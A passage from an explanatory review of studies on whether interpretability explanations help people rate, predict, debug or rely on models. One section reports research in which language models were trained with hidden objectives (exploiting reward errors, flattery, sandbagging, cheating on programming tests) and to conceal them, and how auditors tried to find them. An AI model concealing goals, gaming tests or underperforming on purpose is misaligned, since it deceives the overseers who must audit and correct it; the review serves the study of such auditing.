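The published groups scored better than random ones in all five circuits, so the experts had found real structure. But none of the published groups scored high, and in the colours circuit the heads fit their own group hardly better than the next-best one. The agent's best run scored better than the experts in three circuits, although the best of 15 runs will look good partly through luck.

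The test checks only how researchers grouped the heads, not how they described them. If every head in a group had the same wrong description, the score would be just as high. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems they found.

### Agreement about answers and about experiments

When an answer key is doubtful, researchers can instead test explanations on networks built so that their workings are known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow specific programs, so the role of each part was known in advance. AI agents examined the parts, proposed a role for each, and planned and ran an experiment to test the proposal. Two computer science graduate students then scored samples of the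 agents' work without knowing which model had produced it. Both had machine learning experience but were not established experts in interpretability.

The researchers measured how far the two raters agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *pₒ* is the share of items on which the raters agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

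If two raters each accept 90% of explanations independently, they will agree on 82% of them by chance, because both accept 81% and both reject 1%. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two raters with these acceptance rates who agree on 85% of explanations have a kappa of only 0.17. For ratings on a three-point scale, the researchers used a version of kappa that counts a one-point difference as half a disagreement.

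| What the raters judged | Kappa, first sample | Kappa, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description of a part match its known role? | 0.80 (110 items) | 0.83 (68 items) |
| Is the summary of the network's whole task right? | 0.96 (62 items) | 0.96 (40 items) |
| Would the planned experiment test the claim? | 0.46 (110 items) | 0.37 (68 items) |

For the first two questions, the raters had the correct answer and only had to decide whether two texts meant the same thing. Nobody has such an answer for a model that a company wants to release, so a reviewer of that model has to ask the third question, on which the two raters agreed much less. The gap in agreement was large in both samples, but its exact size is uncertain because kappa also depends on how evenly raters use the scale.

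An example shows why the third question is hard. One network takes a series of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An agent proposed that a certain attention head computes this fraction from the earlier positions. To test this, the agent planned to replace the head's output with its average output and see whether the network's answers got worse.

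If the planned experiment succeeded, it would show that the network needs the head, but not how the head works. The head could attend equally to every earlier position and average the results, or it could attend mainly to the x's. Khan and colleagues scored the plan as partly sound for this reason. The head attends equally to all earlier positions, but one agent wrongly described it as attending more to the x's. The experiment could have succeeded without exposing that error.

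A good written plan may also fail to produce good results. The agent based on GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, averaging 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Its descriptions of the parts scored lower than those from agents based on Claude and Gemini, which wrote weaker plans but more reliable code.

A reader who sees only the final answer may not be able to tell whether anyone ran a test. The researchers gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code without telling it what steps to follow. It summarized the networks' tasks correctly 77% of the time, the same rate as the agent that had to test its ideas. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network's activity, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Its descriptions of the individual parts scored lower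 than the agent's.

Observing parts without intervening on them led to clearer mistakes in a test on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, as it added three numbers. Khan and colleagues deliberately included parts that seemed to carry the answer but had little effect when removed. The Gemini-based agent described seven of the ten parts wrongly, often because it treated a signal that matched the answer as proof that the part helped produce it. The Claude-based agent got eight right and two partly right.

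### Are experts stricter or more accurate?

Professional experience doesn't guarantee that people understand an interpretability tool. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020) examined how data scientists used such tools. In a later interview study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021), ten machine learning practitioners used a new tool on a practical task. Most could answer questions with it but struggled with background ideas, such as how likely each class was before considering the evidence. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need a tutorial. Both studies concerned tools that explain predictions, not a network's internal parts.

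*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compares how experts and beginners rate explanations of a network's internal parts. The explanations come from a system that answers plain questions about the network, such as which of its parts respond to dogs. The system looks up stored statistics about the parts, and a language model turns them into an answer. Fifteen people gave 612 evaluations in total, scoring answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness.

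| Average rating | Beginners | Intermediate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about a network that generates faces | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |
| Answers about a network that classifies images | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Experts gave lower average scores than beginners on all seven qualities for both networks. For the image classifier, the gap was largest for trustworthiness, which averaged 4.43 among beginners and 3.60 among experts. Two AI judges gave higher scores overall than the average person. Only nine people rated each network, so each average in the table depends on a few individuals.

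The raters also barely agreed with one another. They gave the same score 32% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance (the study reports kappa values of −0.02 and −0.01). Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts' stricter standards, but the gap between beginners and experts, 0.41 points for one network and 0.65 for the other, is too small to explain why more than a fifth of pairs of scores differed by at least two points. They also argue that the raters agreed in practice, because 76% to 78% of pairs were within one point of each other. But people who mostly choose 3, 4 or 5 will usually score within a point of each other by chance. If 25% of ratings were 3, 45% were 4 and 30% were 5, randomly assigned, 85% of pairs would be that close.

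It is also unclear whether the experts were strict about the right things. They rated the answers about the face generator 3.63 for correctness, while an automatic check on a separate set of test questions found that about 98% of the figures the system quoted matched the stored statistics. The experts may have seen that accurate figures can still support a poor interpretation, or they may just mark harder. In the psychology experiments with circular explanations, researchers knew which explanations were bad and could show that experts rated those lower. Chouman and colleagues did not include answers with known errors, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the experts would have caught more of them than the beginners.

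## Do explanations help people predict a model or find its flaws?

Explanations have helped people predict a model's behaviour on some tasks and made no measurable difference on others. People looking for flaws have often relied on the model's wrong answers rather than on the explanations. In a study that measured both ratings and usefulness, people's ratings of an explanation were a poor predictor of whether it would help.

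Predicting a model's behavior and finding its flaws are both stronger tests of an explanation than ratings, because the researchers know the right answer. Suppose a unit in an image network responds to blue backgrounds, but its label is "birds". A rater who sees the unit's top images, ten birds against a blue sky, will probably approve the label. Someone who uses the label to predict which of two new images activates the unit more will choose a sparrow on a lawn over an empty blue sky, and the error will lower their score.

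### How the tests work

The first two rows of the table cover the two prediction tests that Hase and Bansal used in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes the two tests in the other rows, which are for finding a model's flaws.

| Test | What people do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | Study inputs with the model's answers and explanations, then predict its answers to new inputs | Study the same inputs and answers without explanations |
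| Counterfactual prediction | See an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predict its answer to an edited version | See the input and the answer only |
| Spotting a flaw | See a flawed model's answers with explanations, say what is wrong with its reasons and whether they trust it | See the answers only |
| Choosing a model | See explanations from two models that score about equally, one with a planted flaw, and pick one | Guessing, which is right half of the time |

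The comparison matters because people can predict a model fairly well without understanding it. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier labelled about 81% of reviews correctly, so anyone who always labels reviews correctly would predict about 81% of its answers without an explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers that strategy's accuracy to 50%.

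An explanation can also reveal the model's answer. LIME, for example, estimates the model's output as well as giving a weight for each input, so forward prediction has to test people on different examples from the ones explained. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study in which people saw only the explanations and predicted the model's answers well from some of them, perhaps only because those explanations contained the answers. It also lists a study in which highlighted image regions did not help people predict a model that answers questions about pictures.

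Even a well-controlled test measures how useful an explanation is, not how faithful it is, because people may predict a model well from a rule that matches its answers but not how it computes them.

### Which image activates the unit?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people can predict single units in image networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks, which excluded people who failed obvious questions, answered too fast or took part more than once.

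On each trial, a worker saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The worker then had to pick which of two new images, shown between the two sets, activates the unit more. The reference images were the explanation and came without a label, so the worker had to see what the strong ones had in common. Each worker completed 40 trials, each about a different unit, and 30 workers saw each unit.

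The researchers compared ordinary photographs from the dataset with feature visualisations as reference images. Feature visualisations are synthetic images that an algorithm makes by adjusting the pixels until the unit's activation is very high. The researchers describe dataset photographs and feature visualisations as the two most widely used methods for explaining single units.

Workers shown photographs chose correctly about 80% of the time in every network. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it on about 60% of trials. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tested both. The other two networks were vision transformers, which the researchers tested only with photographs because there was no generally accepted way to make feature visualisations for them. Feature visualisations helped more in a network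 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, but still far less than photographs did.

No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was the smallest tested and almost ten years old, and the newest designs scored lower. The researchers had hoped that larger networks would be easier to understand, because a network with more units might need fewer of them to do several jobs at once. The networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters in GoogLeNet to 89 million in ConvNeXt, and the training sets from one million images to 400 million. Accuracy at classifying images ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were no easier to predict from photographs and may have been harder to predict from feature visualisations.

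All nine networks are much smaller than current language models, so the finding may not hold at that scale. It also covers only single units. A larger network might spread each concept over many units, in which case its features could be clearer even if its units were not. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the network stores features in individual units.

Their most important result came from making the task harder. In the first version, the two new images were the ones that activate the unit most and least in the dataset. The researchers then repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, where an image still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With feature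 visualisations, accuracy fell close to chance.

People did not reliably predict a unit well in the harder versions just because they had predicted it well in the easy one. The researchers also checked whether the harder images formed a separate group that activates the unit for some other reason, but they found no sign of one, because the activations tapered off smoothly. Someone who has seen only a unit's strongest examples, as most raters of labels have, therefore knows little about how it behaves on other images.

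The study compared workers with chance and does not describe a control group that saw the two new images without references. This is less of a problem than in most prediction studies, because workers saw a different unit on every trial and could not learn how any one unit behaves. But if strongly activating images tend to look busier or more colourful, people would beat 50% without any explanation.

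The method is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Predicting a model's answers

Most earlier prediction studies tested explanations of a model's answers, not of its internal parts. Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests in which 32 trained students made 2,166 predictions about two models' answers. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

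They compared five methods, including LIME. Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. The prototype method shows a similar case the model has learned from, and the decision-boundary method shows which edits would flip the answer. The fifth method combined the other four. Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had answered as it did. The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, from before they saw explanations.

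| Method | Income: rating | Income: change in accuracy | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| All four combined | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method significantly improved counterfactual prediction, by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 overlapping comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were around 10 points either way, so several methods could have real effects that the study was too small to detect.

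The combined method had the second-highest rating for the income model but improved students' accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal also checked whether individual students predicted better after explanations they had rated more highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was similar. Ratings might still be slightly informative, but a researcher who collected only ratings would not have learned which explanations helped students predict the model.

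One of their examples shows how an explanation can seem clear and still not help. The model rated this review as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The students then had to predict the model's answer for an edited version that began "A teary film". Anchor's rule applied only to texts that contain "bittersweet", so it gave them no basis for a prediction. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

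The students in this study always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the change. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by assigning each person to only one condition. The researchers recruited 1,150 crowd workers and analysed data from about 240 for each of three image tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. They saw no explanations while predicting.

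The explanations were saliency maps. The study had two comparison groups: one saw no explanations, and the other saw placebo maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the model. The placebo maps control for the possibility that any highlighting makes people pay closer attention. The table shows the average percentage of the model's answers that people predicted correctly, for the two comparison groups and three of the six explanation methods.

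| What people saw | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Colin and colleagues define the usefulness of a method as a ratio:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy of people who saw explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who did not}}$$

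On the first task, Grad-CAM scored 82.5/61.6, or 1.34. The model in that task told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, which is easy to see when a map highlights the snow. The gains on the leaves task were smaller, though three of the six methods helped significantly. None helped on the fox task, for which the researchers had picked two species that the model often confused.

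They suggest that a map shows which part of the image the model uses, but not which detail of that part affects its output. Knowing that the model uses the ears doesn't help if both foxes have similar ears and the model responds to some detail of the ears' shape. In support of this, methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two classes.

Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their results support this only weakly. Unrelated maps lowered accuracy by three or four points on two tasks and raised it slightly on the third.

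They also compared the methods' usefulness to people with a common automatic measure of faithfulness, which removes the pixels a map marks as important and records how far the model's confidence falls. Methods that scored well on this measure were not more useful to people, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. A good score on an automatic test of faithfulness therefore doesn't show that people can use the explanation, which has to be tested separately.

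### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The most striking positive case comes from chess. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters, including Vladimir Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju.

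The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with weaker lines it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a direction in the network's activity that used as few neurons as possible and separated the chosen line from the weaker ones at every step. They kept a concept only if it helped another AI system learn to play such positions and contained information absent from human games. They then used positions that strongly fit the concept as puzzles.

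Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth. Together they solved 13 of 52 before and 24 of 52 after. In a simple test that treats every answer as independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

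One concept combined better placement of a player's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. A grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on it before the lesson and two of four afterwards. With another concept, which favours space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

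But the study doesn't describe any grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Any improvement might have come from an easier second set or from practice with this kind of puzzle. Adding an untaught group still wouldn't show whether the concepts mattered, because the lesson consisted of AlphaZero's own analysis. Studying its moves in any 12 difficult positions might have taught the players just as much about its style. A better comparison would give some players a lesson on positions chosen at random.

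The researchers did make this kind of comparison for their AI student. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that positions chosen with a random direction would not have helped the student improve. It is also a little more cautious about the grandmasters, saying the results "suggest" an improvement where the 2023 version says they "show" one.

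### Looking for a planted flaw

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave image classifiers several kinds of flaw and checked whether explanations revealed them. One flaw was reliance on a spurious cue, a signal that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. They planted the cue by placing every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model labelled empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy. Maps of the important pixels highlighted the backgrounds.

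The maps were less helpful for finding other flaws. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a model trained on the correct labels. Resetting a network's final layers left some methods' maps almost unchanged, as in Adebayo's earlier sanity checks.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and the maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings for three types of map.

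| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels mostly because its answers were wrong, and they hardly used the maps. They also rejected the model with the reset layer and one tested on unfamiliar breeds, mainly for the same reason.

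Testers were least sure about the model that relied on the background, which was the flaw the maps showed best. Most said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the model's median rating was the same as that of the model without a flaw. So people could notice something odd in an explanation without treating it as a reason to reject the model.

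The study had no group that saw the answers without the maps, so it can't show how much the maps changed anyone's decision. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that most people recognise common dogs. Participants might have relied on the maps more in a task where they couldn't tell whether an answer was right, such as reading medical scans.

The testers had an advantage because a background is easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined cases where the user doesn't know what the spurious cue might be. They tested pixel maps, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to chosen concepts, and a method that ranks the training examples behind an answer. All three were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Pixel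 maps also sometimes pointed to a spurious cue in models that did not use one.

This conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether an explanation method can detect an unknown cue, and according to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective".

### Searching a language model for a hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the way its training scored answers, and to conceal this when asked. They then ran a game in which four teams of researchers, who knew nothing about the objective, had to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. It also cites a second game, in which investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those trained to underperform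 on purpose.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, so people can do it, but four teams are too few to show which tools led to success. The game is also hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. AuditBench tests the tools, and its results apply to human investigators only if people use the tools in a similar way.

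Each of the 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters users, one is secretly hostile to AI regulation, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted the behaviour in each model using either example conversations that display it or documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These two choices give four versions of each behaviour.

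The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tools.

| What the agent had besides chat | Average success rate |
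|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

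The three best tools get the model to produce text in unusual ways, such as continuing a raw document or writing the user's side of the conversation, without examining its internals. The benefit came from the helper model, which wrote varied prompts that the agent seldom produced on its own. Without the helper model, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

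Five of the tools, including an SAE and "activation oracles" (language models trained to describe activations in words), used the model's internal activity. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained with documents, but made almost no difference on those trained with conversations. They lowered success by three or four points on models with the stronger training against confessing. The SAE gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

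Interpretability did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, which pointed to features about regulation and criticism of governments, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two text-only tools. So far, interpretability has improved on plain chat for some models, but better ways of questioning the model have usually helped more. AuditBench gave the agent no access to training data, so it can't show how interpretability compares with reading that data.

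Other cases show why a correct clue may not be enough. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The SAE features related to the format of competitive programming problems were a good lead, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. The model steered towards honesty caused a different problem. It often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

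Allowing ten guesses also inflates the success rates. An agent that always listed ten common faults, such as flattery and self-promotion, would get some right without investigating anything. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report the score for such a list, which would be the null baseline. Comparisons between tools are still informative because the agent had ten guesses with every tool.

### Does success on a planted flaw carry over?

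Nobody has a complete list of a model's unplanted flaws, so nobody can say what share of them a method misses. Researchers can at least measure a detection rate for flaws they plant. Failures on planted flaws probably also occur in ordinary reviews, because an agent that can't follow up a good clue when it knows there is something to find is unlikely to do better when it doesn't know.

Success with planted flaws carries over less reliably to flaws that develop on their own. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity, and earlier research cited by Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators can detect traces of the training in that part. A flaw that develops gradually over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaws. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded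 on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which type is most like a future model with a flaw that nobody planted.

The image study by Colin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Explanations helped most with the huskies and wolves, where the researchers had trained the model on a biased set of images. They didn't help with the foxes, where an ordinary model made mistakes nobody had planned. This is only one comparison, and the similarity of the two foxes could explain the difference just as well.

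When a flaw is planted, the investigator also knows there is something to find. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often investigators would report a flaw in a model that has none. Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms of this kind when they tested models without a spurious cue. Adding unaltered models to AuditBench would show how common false alarms are, although unaltered models can also have faults that an investigator might rightly report.

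The detection rate matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and that the method never flags a healthy model. If the method detects 51% of such flaws, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 11%. If it detects only 22%, the chance is still about 16%. The reviewer can't tell which rate applies, because both come from tests on planted flaws. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

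Flaws that developers discover by accident would make a fairer test. Researchers could take a model whose fault was discovered only after release and see whether investigators who haven't heard about the fault can find it. An AI investigator would need to have finished training before the fault became public, because its training data might otherwise include the answer.

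## Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Explanations often make people accept more of an AI system's wrong answers, usually by a few percentage points, but people tend to accept more of its right answers too. So whether explanations improve people's decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong. Nearly all of this research concerns explanations of single answers, not of a network's internal parts. But a reviewer could make the same mistake as a user who accepts a convincing wrong answer, by approving a model because an explanation of it sounds convincing.

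### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. To measure them, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers without saying which are which, and count each kind separately:

$$\text{overreliance}=\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers shown}}\qquad\text{underreliance}=\frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{right answers shown}}$$

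Overall agreement with the AI can't replace separate counts of how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures by 10 points. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, people judge 60% of them correctly with or without the explanation. If only a tenth are wrong, the share they judge correctly rises from 68% to 76%. In both cases people have only become more willing to accept answers, including 60% of the wrong ones, even though the second result looks like better judgement.

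Many experiments therefore make the AI wrong half of the time. The drawback is that most AI products are right more often, and people who notice frequent errors may check more carefully than ordinary users do.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that objectively measured whether people rely on AI at the right times. Thirteen measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. Sixteen reported how often the final decision was correct, a measure that doesn't separate the two errors.

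Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have made the same mistake without it. To account for this, researchers can have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and count how often they switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Twenty of the 22 studies used this procedure. It makes the AI's influence easier to isolate, but it differs from using a chatbot, where people usually see the AI's answer before they have worked out their own.

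### Trust and preference can favour the worse explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer and explained it with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The table shows results for the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation.

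| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got it wrong after a wrong recommendation had given the recommended answer. This happened 37% of the time with the photographs and 52% of the time with the ingredients. A company that chose between the two by asking users would have picked the ingredients, which led to more overreliance.

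A forward prediction test would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers using the same two kinds of explanation, and they were right 64% of the time with both. Their preferences were also reversed, with 62% choosing the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study an AI's explanations to predict its answers but can ignore them when making their own decisions.

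The explanations helped overall. People who saw them made 74% of their decisions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation and 46% for people without an AI, though the last two groups had fewer than 20 people each. The clearest result is the difference between the two explanations, which doesn't show that either caused more overreliance than a recommendation alone would have.

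Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a similar mismatch among 136 people who judged an AI's answers to questions about short texts. People who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with its explanations, did worse. One word-highlighting method received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who used it scored highest, though the differences in score between methods were not significant. The AI was also wrong half the time, so a suspicious person would have done well without understanding anything. With a more accurate AI, the link between trust and poor performance might disappear or reverse.

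### Two early results

Several studies before 2020 had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in these studies the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study, people alone spotted 51.1% of deceptive reviews, people with the AI's help spotted 74.6%, and the AI alone spotted 87.0%. People could have improved this much just by following the AI more often.

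Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In every condition, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not help significantly more than showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net change was small.

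In a pilot study with 150 people, some participants saw only the words that supported the AI's answer highlighted, while others also saw the words that supported the opposite answer, in another colour. Those who saw both overrelied on the AI less, which suggests that highlighting both sides may help. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop before reaching the complaint.

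Highlighted words only partly explain how a model works, so a more faithful explanation might do better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a completely faithful explanation in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that multiplied characteristics such as floor area by fixed numbers and added the results. Some people saw these numbers, which were the whole model, and others saw only the predicted price. Some versions of the model used two characteristics and others eight, but all gave the same predictions.

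In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-characteristic model's numbers were best at predicting its output. They did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had an unusual layout, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct this mistake than people who couldn't.

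The later experiments suggest that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see its numbers corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, seeing the numbers was essentially no longer a disadvantage for participants who also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments.

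This study is the closest to mechanistic interpretability of the reliance studies discussed here, because participants saw the model's actual workings. These were at most eight numbers, far fewer than the features and connections in a typical account of a circuit. The participants were also ordinary people, and researchers used to reading models might be less easily distracted. Still, the result shows that a faithful explanation can make errors harder to notice.

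In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues combined studies of whether people helped by an AI are more accurate when it also gives explanations. According to Pafla and colleagues, only nine of several hundred studies met the criteria. Together, these nine showed no significant difference in accuracy with and without explanations.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked, whether or not the justification is faithful.

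*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no style questions, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person answered eight questions, four of which Theta got wrong. Theta's answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The last column of the table is the average of people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on the questions it got wrong.

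| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The figures in the middle column are high partly because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative. An explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by almost 5 when it was wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

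People also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so no one could have used these ratings to tell which answers were wrong.

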